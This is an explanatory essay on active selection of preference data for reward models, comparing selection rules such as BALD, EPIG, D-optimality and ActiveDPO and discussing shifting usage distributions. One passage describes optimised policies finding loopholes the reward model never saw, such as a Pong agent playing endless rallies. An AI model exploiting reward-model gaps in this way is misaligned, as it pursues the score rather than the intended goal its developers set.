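# Active selection of preference data for reward models, and its effect on prompts outside current use

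## What is chosen when preference labels are collected

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to prompts. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgment because training requires far more judgments than people can supply. The network learns to score responses from preference labels, which are judgments, by a person or another model, that one of two responses to a prompt is better. Labels are expensive, and active selection aims to reduce the number needed. A program picks the prompts and responses that seem likely to improve the reward model most, and labellers judge only those. Random selection instead draws prompts and responses uniformly from the same pool.

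Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the basic method to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip in each pair. With 700 of these labels, the robots came close on all eight tasks to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The researchers already used active selection to choose the clips, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

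### From prompt to policy

InstructGPT, an OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is the clearest example of the loop for a language model. The reward model's training set held about 33,000 prompts, mostly requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the models, plus some that the labellers wrote. For each prompt, a language model wrote several responses, and a labeller ranked between four and nine of them. Each pair of responses in a ranking amounts to one preference label, so a ranking of four gives six labels and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on those pairs.

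The policy is the language model that produces the responses. In reinforcement learning, it receives a prompt and writes a response, which the reward model scores. Training then shifts the policy towards responses that score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The improved policy can write the next batch of candidates, and the loop repeats. A reward model can also filter responses without further training of the policy. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests reward models this way by having each one pick the best of eight responses to prompts kept out of its training.

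Labelling takes most of the money and time. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Labels also come from chat products that show a user two answers and ask which is better, and many teams use a model as the judge instead of human labellers. Lambert adds that the responses should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write differently and a reward model is most useful on the kind of text it was trained on. A team therefore cannot buy one large set of labels and keep using it for years.

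### What one label teaches

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 3 and the other scores 1, the difference is 2 and the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first with probability 0.88. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the choices that labellers actually made, and the loss for a single label is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example the loss is 0.13 if the labeller agrees and 2.13 if the labeller prefers the other response, so a confident error pulls on the network's weights much harder than a confirmed guess.

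Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO applies the same loss directly to the policy instead of training a separate reward model. The policy then contains an implicit reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β is a constant. The full expression has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Most questions about selecting labels are the same for DPO as for a separate reward model.

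The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 3 and 1. A label therefore constrains only the relative scores of two responses to the same prompt. It affects scores on other prompts through the weights that all prompts share. Training can sometimes generalise well beyond the prompts it covers. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise and answer questions about code, and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This finding is informal and concerns the policy rather than the reward model, but it is a reason not to assume that a reward model fails wherever it lacks labels. It remains uncertain how far a label's effect extends to other prompts.

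Labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the uncertainty that comes from such disagreement, which more labels cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which they could reduce. Active selection aims to reduce epistemic uncertainty. A pair on which people split evenly can look very uncertain even though labelling it would do little to improve the reward model.

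### What the selector controls

Whoever collects labels makes up to three choices: which prompt to use, which two responses to compare, and whether to ask for a label. Active selection methods differ in which of these choices they automate.

Prompt selection usually gets the least attention. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, observe that most practical systems draw prompts uniformly at random from a pool, generate two responses to each and send every pair to a labeller. Their own method chooses the prompt and both responses. Some earlier methods choose the prompt and one response and pick the other response at random, while others choose only the responses and take the prompts as given. This difference matters a great deal for prompts outside current use, because a rule that chooses only among responses leaves the mix of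 prompts unchanged and so cannot shift labels from one kind of prompt to another.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) presents a method that processes preference pairs as they arrive and requests a label only if the model's uncertainty about the answer is above a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the model's own prediction as the label. With about half the usual number of queries, the resulting model matched one trained with DPO on the full set of labels. However, the method relies on the uncertainty estimate. If the model is confident but wrong about an unusual prompt, no labeller is asked, and the wrong prediction is used in training as if it were a labeller's answer.

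Any of these choices can be random or active. An active method uses a selection rule, a formula that ranks the candidates for labelling, and a fair comparison with random selection changes only that rule. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for DPO. Both arms had the same prompt pool, starting policy, procedure for generating responses and number of labels per round. The random arm drew pairs uniformly from the candidates, while the active arm ranked prompts by how varied the policy's responses to them were, then ranked pairs by the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. The active arm gained little or nothing over the random arm on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a saving in labels needs to be demonstrated each time.

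Random selection favors no prompt within its pool, so the labeled prompts have roughly the same mix as the pool. In InstructGPT's data, which was over 96% English, 45.6% of prompts were requests to generate text and 1.9% were requests to extract information from a text. A thousand prompts drawn at random would therefore include about 456 generation tasks and 19 extraction tasks. If the pool follows the current usage distribution, the mix of prompts that users send now, prompts that are rare in use will also be rare among the labels.

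### Three kinds of gap

A reward model can meet something it was not taught in three different ways, and they call for different remedies.

A type of prompt may be missing from the pool available for selection. OpenAI's researchers took prompts from the Playground and left out the traffic of customers who ran the models inside their own products. No selection rule, random or active, could have picked a kind of request that came only from those products. The solution is to add prompts to the pool. At the start of the project, users of the older models seldom wrote instructions, so the same team asked labellers to write some.

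A prompt type may also be in the pool but never get a label. Only this gap is caused by the selector, since the prompts were available to label. Random selection can leave the same gap, but with a probability that can be calculated beforehand. A type that makes up one prompt in a thousand has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random draw of a thousand, and under 1% from a draw of five thousand. An active rule gives no such assurance, because a type that its formula ranks low can go without labels however large the budget grows.

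The last case is a familiar prompt with a new kind of response, which arises because the policy changes as it trains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how an optimised policy can arrive at styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the preference data, so that the reward model has to extrapolate. For example, when Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning of training, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is partly meant to limit this problem. Rafailov and colleagues note that it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. In the error bound of *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026),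 one term depends on how poorly the labelled data cover the new policy's responses, so labelling responses closer to that policy can also help by shrinking this term. A selector can narrow or widen the gap in coverage through the pairs it chooses, but it can only choose from responses that a model has already written.

Experiments often mix these cases. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on one preference dataset and tests them on others, where the prompts, response styles and instructions to labellers may all differ. This is a sensible test of whether a reward model generalizes, but it cannot show that a selection rule caused poor performance. Showing that requires training two reward models on the same number of labels from the same pool, one selected actively and the other at random, and testing both on the prompts that the active rule passed over.

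The test also has to report accuracy on those prompts separately. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of their training labellers with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4 points). If such a model's accuracy fell to 50% on extraction tasks and stayed the same on the rest, its overall accuracy would fall by about 0.4 points, which is no more than the margin of error.

### Whether the saving has a price

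Even if active selection reduces the number of labels needed, training a reward model this way may make it less reliable on unfamiliar prompts, meaning those that are rare in or absent from current use. There are good arguments both for and against expecting this.

One argument for selecting labels according to present use is that labels should be collected where they make a difference, and labels for prompts that nobody sends make none. Kaufmann and colleagues make a version of this argument for reinforcement learning in general. They say that improving the reward model in situations the current policy may never visit leads to wasteful queries, so a good rule favours situations the policy does visit. This is hard to dispute for a robot with one fixed task. But a language model's users can start sending new kinds of prompts next month, and the labels that looked wasteful would have prepared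 the reward model for them.

The other argument is that a rule that targets uncertainty should select exactly these prompts. *ActiveDPO* (2025) favours combinations of prompt and responses that differ most from those already labelled. Das and colleagues prove that random selection can fail where such a rule would succeed. Their example has N prompts, each with a better and a worse response. In all but one, the two responses differ along the same feature. In the odd prompt, they differ mostly along a second feature, and the better response looks slightly worse on the first. The labeller almost never errs. If the budget of T labels is much smaller than N, a random draw will probably miss the odd prompt, and the reward model will put all its weight on the first feature. It then gets every ordinary prompt right and the odd one wrong. The probability of this outcome is at least 1 − 2T/N, which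 is 98% for 100 labels and 10,000 prompts. Their active rule selects whichever comparison the existing labels leave most uncertain, and in this example it would reach the odd prompt by its second selection.

The proof is sound, but the example makes active selection look better than it would in practice. Its features are given in advance and clearly distinguish the odd prompt from the rest, whereas a real reward model has to represent an unfamiliar prompt as unfamiliar before any rule can select it on that basis. Das and colleagues also judge a policy by its single worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the error left by random selection would be negligible. A developer could reasonably accept that error if they care only about today's average user, but not if they expect the odd prompt to become common. Whether the error is acceptable therefore depends on the target distribution,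 the mix of prompts on which the reward model ought to be accurate, which no selection rule can determine.

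## Deciding which prompts the reward model must serve

A developer who wants the most informative labels must first decide what they should be informative about. Suppose a pool contains requests for cover letters, questions about tax forms and garbled text that a program copied from web pages. A label on a pair of cover letters teaches the reward model about cover letters and perhaps about other business writing. A label on the garbled text might change the model's weights more, because nothing else in the training data resembles it, without improving any answer that anyone will read. Which label is worth paying for depends on the target distribution, the mix of inputs the model is meant to handle. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning*, argue that a target distribution always exists, at least implicitly, because someone will eventually use the model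 on some mix of inputs. If the team collecting the labels does not choose that mix, the pool or the selection formula determines it by default.

### Four possible targets

The easiest target is the existing prompt pool. Random selection already targets it, and an active rule can too if it treats a random sample of the pool as the prompts on which the reward model must be accurate. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) suggest this in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* for cases where the developer has no better target. But a pool mostly reflects how someone assembled it, and one scraped from the web may contain many prompts that no user would ask.

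A developer could instead target current usage by sampling recent requests. Labellers should not read private messages, but Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that a selection rule can use inputs as a target without anyone labelling them. A program could estimate how much labelling each candidate from a public pool would inform the reward model's predictions on private requests, and labellers would then see only the public prompts. For a reward model, the program would also have to generate a pair of responses to each private request.

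A developer could instead aim at forecast usage, the mix of prompts it expects during the months when the reward model and the policy trained with it will be in use. This is the mix that matters to future users, but nobody can sample it.

The most cautious choice is the worst case over prompt types, where the developer lists the types and judges the reward model by the one it scores least accurately. Das and colleagues' proof about the odd prompt used an extreme version, in which every prompt was its own type. The developer doesn't have to forecast future use, because if accuracy on each type holds steady, no mix of the listed types can bring average accuracy below that of the worst one. However, a type that almost nobody uses then counts as much as writing or tutoring. A type on which labellers disagree could also remain the least accurate however many labels it received, so the developer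 would have to compare accuracy on each type with what is achievable for that type. The guarantee also doesn't cover types missing from the list.

### Information about weights and information about predictions

Selection rules differ in whether they require a target distribution. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) requires one, while Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) has none in its formula.

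In the setting of preference labels, let x be a candidate for labelling, which consists of a prompt and two responses, and let y be the label, which records the response that the labeller prefers. Let θ be one possible setting of the reward model's weights. The labels collected so far leave many settings plausible, and p(θ) gives the probability of each. A single setting predicts the label with probability p(y|x, θ), and averaging those predictions over all settings gives p(y|x). Finally, H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. Then

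BALD(x) = H[p(y|x)] − E_θ[H[p(y|x, θ)]],

where E_θ is the average over settings, weighted by p(θ). The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew the right weights, which comes from labellers who disagree or make mistakes. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty, and the result is the amount that the label should reveal about the weights.

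EPIG needs three more symbols. Let x′ be a target input, again a prompt with two responses, drawn from the target distribution p_target, and let y′ be the label it would receive. Then

EPIG(x) = E[ H[p(y′|x′)] − H[p(y′|x′, x, y)] ],

where E is the average over target inputs x′ from p_target and over the possible labels y of the candidate, weighted by p(y|x). The first entropy is the uncertainty about the target's label now, and the second is the uncertainty after the reward model has learned that candidate x received label y. EPIG therefore measures how much a label on one comparison should improve predictions about the comparisons in the target. Kirsch and colleagues trace the idea to David MacKay, who proposed it in 1992 under the name "mean marginal information gain".

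A small example shows how BALD and EPIG differ. Suppose only two settings of the weights, A and B, remain plausible, and they are equally likely. For some candidate, A predicts with probability 0.9 that the first response wins, and B predicts it with probability 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each setting's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. BALD is therefore 0.53 bits, whatever A and B predict on the target prompts. If they give identical predictions on every target prompt, finding out which setting is right doesn't change those predictions, and EPIG is zero. If they disagree as sharply on every target prompt as they do on the candidate, EPIG is 0.32 bits.

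EPIG can never exceed BALD, because the candidate's label affects predictions about the target only through what it reveals about the weights. But the gap between them has no upper limit, as Bickford Smith and colleagues prove for a flexible curve-fitting model whose user cares about predictions between 0 and 1. As the observations grow in number and move further from that interval, BALD rises to infinity while the information about those predictions falls to zero.

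The target also adds computation. With K sampled settings of the weights and M sampled target inputs, scoring a candidate for a yes-or-no label takes on the order of K steps with BALD and M times K steps with EPIG.

### When the wrong target loses to random selection

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared BALD and EPIG with random selection on a simple task, in which the model had to learn which of two classes a point on a plane belonged to. The pool held 100,000 unlabelled points. Each run began with two labelled points from each class and continued until it had used a budget of 50 labels. The researchers ran each rule 100 times with different random seeds and measured accuracy on separate test points. BALD did far worse than random selection, while EPIG did better.

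The pool and the test points followed the same distribution, so a change in the inputs cannot explain the failure. Most points lay near the centre, but a pool that large also contains some very distant ones. The model was most uncertain about those, so BALD kept selecting them. Accuracy under BALD fell further as the researchers enlarged the pool, because a larger pool contains more distant points. A team that gathers millions of prompts before applying such a rule could end up with a worse reward model than if it had gathered fewer.

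Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that rarity is a poor guide to relevance, because an unusual input can share features with common ones and teach the model a lot about them. They therefore object to filtering out seemingly irrelevant prompts and then applying BALD to the rest. EPIG measures how much a candidate's label is expected to improve predictions on the target inputs, so a developer who chooses current usage as the target may still end up labelling some prompts that users hardly ever send.

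The same researchers then tested the selection rules on images of handwritten digits, with 300 labels and 20 runs per rule. In one version, the digits 0 to 4 made up 9% of the pool but half of the target. In another, only 1s and 7s mattered and the other eight digits were irrelevant. EPIG beat both BALD and random selection in each version, and its lead over BALD was largest in the version with irrelevant digits. More surprisingly, it still performed well when the researchers withheld the true target and let it use the pool instead. In the version with rare digits, this meant selecting labels for a mix with 9% rare digits and testing on a mix with 50%, so a serious failure on those digits would have shown up in the results.

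This is some evidence that a moderately wrong target can do little harm. I would not lean on it heavily for reward models, however.

The ten digits in these experiments share strokes and curves, but image requests and legal questions may not have comparable features in common. None of the experiments involved preference labels or language models.

### How far requests have moved

The faster usage changes, the more a target based on current usage can go wrong. The longest public series on usage comes from OpenAI Signals, a dataset for which a language model sorts a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) report the shares below from the October 2026 release. The last row is the remainder.

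| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Everything else | 7.6% | 16.9% |

Writing and technical help together lost 21.6 percentage points, so more than a fifth of the requests in the 2024 mix would have to change topic to match the 2026 mix. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the same 26 months. Rijo reports that the share of requests from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

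Shifts of this size can reverse a selection rule's ranking. EPIG averages over the target, so it weights the information a label gives about each prompt type by that type's share. Suppose one candidate would yield 0.32 bits about each media request and nothing about other requests, and another 0.05 bits about each writing request and nothing about others. Under the July 2024 shares, the media candidate scores 0.006 and the writing candidate 0.017. Under the September 2026 shares, the media candidate scores 0.028 and the writing candidate 0.011. A developer who targeted current usage in 2024 would have passed over the label that later became more valuable.

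A request type's share of messages can also be a poor measure of how much people need it. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that technical help fell from 12% of messages to around 5% in the year to July 2025. But daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025, so requests for technical help grew from roughly 54 million a day to about 130 million. A target based on shares would have cut the weight of technical help by more than half, even though its use more than doubled.

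Other products have different mixes. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the chatbot Claude, reported that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on its consumer site in February. Between November 2025 and February, coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12% and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter holidays explain some of the fall in coursework, so anyone relying on a one-week sample could mistake a seasonal change for a trend. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common just before the American filing deadline as on an average day in May.

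Even the current mix of prompts is hard to measure. For mid-2025, Chatterji and colleagues put information seeking at 24% of ChatGPT messages, while OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) puts it at 18.3%. Search Engine Journal notes that both used the same instructions for classifying messages and that OpenAI has not explained the difference. *Signals* also leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so a reward model for those products would need a different sample.

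### Weighing the targets

The case for aiming at current usage is strongest when teams replace their reward models often. Writing's share of usage fell by about half a percentage point a month, so it would fall by about three points over six months of using the same reward model. Ignoring irrelevant material also saves labels, as the experiment with 100,000 points showed.

However, usage partly follows what the system does well. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had signed up earlier sent more messages over time, and attributed this to better models and to users discovering new uses. If a policy answers some type of request badly, people may stop sending it, and its small share of usage then becomes a reason not to collect labels for improving it. A target based on current usage could therefore preserve a weakness, which would become visible only when users returned to that type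 of request.

Forecasting works better for some kinds of prompt than others. Writing's share in the Signals figures was 25.7% in June 2025, and a straight line through the July 2024 and June 2025 figures would have put it at about 14% in September 2026. The actual share was 21.4%, so the forecast would have missed by seven points, while assuming no change would have missed by four. The same method would have predicted the share of information seeking to within half a point. Changes that follow a developer's own launches are easier to foresee, because the developer knows the launch dates and can collect labels beforehand. Media requests jumped in April 2025 after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports another rise, to 7.8% of messages, after a new image model came out in April 2026.

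Kirsch and colleagues concede that ignoring the target can sometimes help, and cite evidence that much of active learning's success comes from a bias towards models that generalise better. Learning about the weights in general might also be a hedge when nobody knows what users will ask next year, though the prompts BALD ranks highest need not resemble those future requests. Some methods for preference data add a term for prompt diversity to BALD, but diverse prompts need not be relevant either.

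The choice therefore depends on what future requests will look like. In Anthropic's February sample, usage had spread over more tasks, and the share of conversations taken up by the ten most common had fallen from 24% to 19%. Yet almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples. This suggests that usage changes mostly because known types of request become more or less common, which favours a broad target over a rule with no target. A broad target starts from current usage and gives extra weight to known but rare types.

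A fixed list of tasks can miss new kinds of requests, however, because they may fall under an old heading. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session that produced a blog post in its coding agent, Claude Code, contained a single human prompt. Both count as writing, but a reward model trained on short exchanges may have seen little that helps it score the result of a long autonomous session. A developer who builds a target from prompt types needs to list the form of the work as well as its topic.

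## Choosing response pairs by uncertainty

Even after a developer has settled on a target and collected suitable prompts, the budget will cover only a small part of the possible comparisons. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 possible pairs, and 500 such prompts make 22,500. A natural way to choose is to label the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are most uncertain. Researchers measure that uncertainty in several ways, and a pair ranked first by one measure may be ranked last by another.

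### Disagreement within an ensemble

A developer can build an ensemble by training several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points, or by attaching several scoring layers to one shared network. Each member predicts the probability that a labeller will prefer the first response. The members should agree when the labels are enough to determine the prediction, but can differ when they aren't, so the spread of their predictions is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

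Suppose every ensemble member predicts 0.5 for one pair, while for another pair half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so a rule that uses only the average treats them the same. BALD, defined in the previous section, measures the uncertainty that a label could remove. For the second pair it is 0.53 bits, or about 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the same as for settings A and B in that section. For the first pair it is zero, because the members all predict an even split among labellers, so one more label cannot show which member is right.

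The spread of the members' score gaps is a simpler measure that some teams might prefer, but it can mislead in a different way. If half the members predict a gap of 3 between the two responses and half predict a gap of 7, the spread is large. But all of them give the first response at least a 95% chance of winning, so a label would yield only about 0.015 nats of information.

Labellers usually work in batches, and the hundred pairs with the highest individual scores may be near copies of one another. Labelling all of them would then teach the model little more than labelling a few. BatchBALD addresses this by scoring a whole batch together. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight selection rules for reward models, including BatchBALD. Their version draws its plausible weights from a Bayesian neural network instead of a trained ensemble, but it estimates the same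 quantity. For a given number of labels, BatchBALD improved the reward model less than the two rules they recommend, and its results varied more during training. They suspect that it depends too heavily on prior assumptions about the network's weights. An ensemble makes different assumptions, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well ensemble disagreement would work.

### Directions that labels already cover

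Other rules need only one model and some linear algebra. Let φ(x, y) be the features of response y to prompt x, a list of d numbers that usually comes from an inner layer of a language model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θ. A comparison then depends only on the feature difference z = φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2), and the score gap is θᵀz. After labellers have judged comparisons z₁ to z_t, the design matrix is

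V = λI + z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_t z_tᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The score of a new comparison is

‖z‖_{V⁻¹} = √(zᵀV⁻¹z).

The weights that are plausible given the labels form an ellipsoid around the best estimate. The ellipsoid is longer in directions with fewer labels, and the score measures how far it extends in the direction of z.

For example, suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and labellers have judged nine comparisons with z = (1, 0). V then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A tenth comparison with z = (1, 0) scores 0.32, while one along the other feature, z = (0, 1), scores 1, and a mix of the two, z = (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.82. After k such labels in one direction, the score there is 1/√(λ + k), so it falls as the error of an average does with more measurements. The rule therefore favours directions with fewer labels, and selects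 a well-covered direction again only when labellers have covered the others to a similar degree.

V depends only on which comparisons the labellers saw, not on the labels they gave, so a developer can choose every pair before labelling starts. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this, because waiting for an answer before choosing each new pair is impractical with a large team of labellers. The method computes features for every response in the pool and lists the differences between the features of responses to the same prompt. An optimisation routine, the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, then finds how often to label each comparison so that the labels are as informative as possible about the weights. If it gives one comparison 1% of a 10,000-label budget, labellers judge that comparison 100 times. The developer needs to fit the reward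 model only once, at the end.

Under this method, two excellent responses with almost the same features make a poor pair, because their difference is close to zero in every direction. Pairing one of them with a worse but very different response is more informative. Showing a labeller a bad answer does no harm, as Scheid and colleagues point out, so the method can ignore quality when selecting pairs to label.

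Scheid and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward lost on the worst prompt in the pool. This limit depends on the number of features and labels but not on the size of the pool, and no method can beat it in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes the reward is exactly linear in features known in advance. Its constants are also large. With two features, 100 labels, λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the error in a predicted gap could be up to about 100 times the comparison's score, although the method's assumptions rule out gaps above 2. At this scale the score is useful for ranking comparisons but not as an error bar.

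### Allowing for the likely answer

A comparison can lie in an unexplored direction and still teach little if every labeller would give the same answer. Shen and colleagues take this into account with Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about a model's weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison contributes

p(1 − p) zzᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The rule, known as D-optimality, looks for the batch whose contributions add up to the matrix with the largest determinant, which makes the volume of the ellipsoid as small as possible.

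There are far too many possible batches to check, so the researchers use an approximation. They start with all the candidates in the batch, each with a weight of 1, and calculate how quickly the determinant changes with each weight. The candidates with the largest effect go to the labellers. By the usual formula for the derivative of a determinant, this is the same as ranking candidates by

p(1 − p) · zᵀM⁻¹z,

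where M is the sum of all the candidates' contributions. In other words, the rule multiplies the squared ellipsoid score by the variance of the label, with M in place of V. Since M describes the candidates, a direction that few of them share scores highly. A second version of the rule also adds the comparisons that labellers have already judged. In both versions M stays fixed while the batch is chosen, so two near copies can both get in. This may be one reason why Shen and colleagues got better results from batches of 125 labels than from batches of 1,000.

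The formula gives the highest information for moderate reward gaps because z² rises as the gap grows, while p(1 − p) falls. With a single feature whose weight is 1, the information in a comparison, z²p(1 − p), is 0.20 for a gap of 1, 0.44 for a gap of 2.4 and 0.17 for a gap of 5. It peaks at 2.4, where labellers choose the better response about 92% of the time. At smaller gaps the responses are too alike to reveal much about the weight, and at larger gaps the labeller's choice is too predictable. Shen and colleagues compare the larger gaps to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

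They chose D-optimality over a related criterion, G-optimality, partly because it does not require anyone to specify the inputs that the model should predict well. This is convenient, but it means that D-optimality does not account for the target distribution. If the plausible weights follow a bell curve, D-optimality is equivalent to reducing the entropy of the weights, as BALD does. Like BALD, it can therefore favor rare but irrelevant prompts.

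The same researchers also tried comparing responses to different prompts. A labeller might see a cover letter and an answer about taxes, each with its own prompt, and decide which better answers its prompt. Allowing these comparisons increases the number of possible pairs from tens of thousands to millions. Learning was faster under all eight rules, and the gain was largest for the rule that selects pairs with a predicted probability close to 0.5.

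It is less clear that the gain would hold with human labellers. In these experiments another reward model supplied the labels, and it can always compare two scores, whereas a person may have no stable preference between a cover letter and an answer about tax. Training a reward model only on comparisons within prompts also does not require its scores for different prompts to share a scale. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a single scale of reward across prompts, and that rewards could change too abruptly from one prompt to another for cross-prompt labels to help. DPO adds a further obstacle, because the part of the implicit reward that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels when the prompts differ.

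### Gradients in place of features

Training a large network changes its features, so its reward is not a weighted sum of fixed features. *ActiveDPO* uses gradients instead. The gradient of a response's implicit reward lists how much that reward would change with a small change in each of the model's weights. The method uses the difference between the two responses' gradients as z and computes the ellipsoid score as before. A comparison scores low if training on it would push the weights in directions earlier labels have already pushed them.

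A full gradient has one entry per model weight, which is too many to store for every candidate. The method therefore computes gradients only for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers often train in place of the full model. It then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Using fewer numbers gave worse results, and using more didn't improve them. The method also scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because magnitude varies with response length and would otherwise influence the ranking. It updates V after adding each comparison to the batch, so that near copies of that comparison immediately score lower.

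The mathematical justification covers very wide, fully connected networks. It relies on two results, and one of them has no proof yet for transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

Using the model's own gradients also ties the selection to that model. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on separate parts of a dataset, then trained each on three different sets of preference labels. One set gave the second model its highest win rate and the first model its lowest, probably because each model needed labels on what its earlier training had left out. Labels selected for one model could therefore be of little use to its successor, even if the two share an architecture.

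### When a label is worth requesting

The rules above rank candidates for a fixed budget. The threshold method of Ji and colleagues instead decides whether to request a label for each pair as it arrives, and leaves the confident cases to the model. In their mathematical analysis, they apply the threshold to the ellipsoid score and prove that the number of label requests has an upper limit, however many pairs arrive. This limit grows with the square of the number of features, and it also grows as the smallest gap between the best response to a prompt and a worse one shrinks.

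For language models, Ji and colleagues replace the ellipsoid score with the size of the predicted reward gap and request a label when the gap is small. With a threshold of 1.5, labellers see the pairs for which the predicted preference probability lies between 0.18 and 0.82. The gap takes very little compute to calculate, but it measures something different from the ellipsoid score. A small gap may mean that the model lacks labels or that people are evenly divided, the two cases that the ensemble example separates. A large gap may come from many similar labels or from a confident guess about a prompt unlike any in the training data. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't extend to this version.

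The near-tie rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses both quantities. It scores each comparison by

D(z) − |θ̂ᵀz|,

where θ̂ᵀz is the estimated gap and D(z) is the half-width of its confidence interval, which is proportional to an ellipsoid score. Consider three comparisons. The first has an estimated gap of 3 and a half-width of 2, the second a gap of 0.2 and a half-width of 1, and the third a gap of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.05. The ellipsoid score would select the first, although its whole interval, from 1 to 5, lies above zero and the better response is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the smallest estimated gap, would choose the third, where the better response is also clear. The near-tie rule gives the three comparisons −1, 0.8 and −0.05, and so selects the only one whose winner is still in doubt.

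In theory, the near-tie rule can need far fewer labels than the ellipsoid rule. Suppose there are d comparisons that each depend on a separate feature, and all have a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. The ellipsoid rule spreads labels almost evenly until the hardest comparison is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The near-tie rule stops labelling the easy comparisons early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. For 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

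However, the proof assumes that no two responses are exactly equal in quality. If two are, the confidence interval always contains zero, and the rule keeps selecting that pair after it has settled all the others. Resolving near ties may also matter little in practice, because the worse of two almost equal responses is almost as useful to the user.

Choosing pairs only for their small gaps can leave much of the feature space unlabeled. In a synthetic test, the same researchers created 100 comparisons with 15 features. Sixty had large gaps and varied in many directions, while 40 had small gaps and differed only along a single direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the 40 small-gap comparisons and left wide confidence intervals around many of the others. It found a statistically certain winner in far fewer comparisons than every other method, including random selection. The test didn't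 measure whether the winners were correct, so it doesn't show that uncertainty sampling got the large-gap comparisons wrong. But a prompt type whose pairs have large predicted gaps could go unlabeled for the same reason.

Favouring pairs with large predicted gaps is also unreliable. In the *ActiveDPO* experiments, a rule that did this performed worse than random selection on Llama 2. The researchers suggest that the rule found the model's mistakes early on, when the model's reward estimates were poor, but later selected pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

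### Labels saved, and on which prompts

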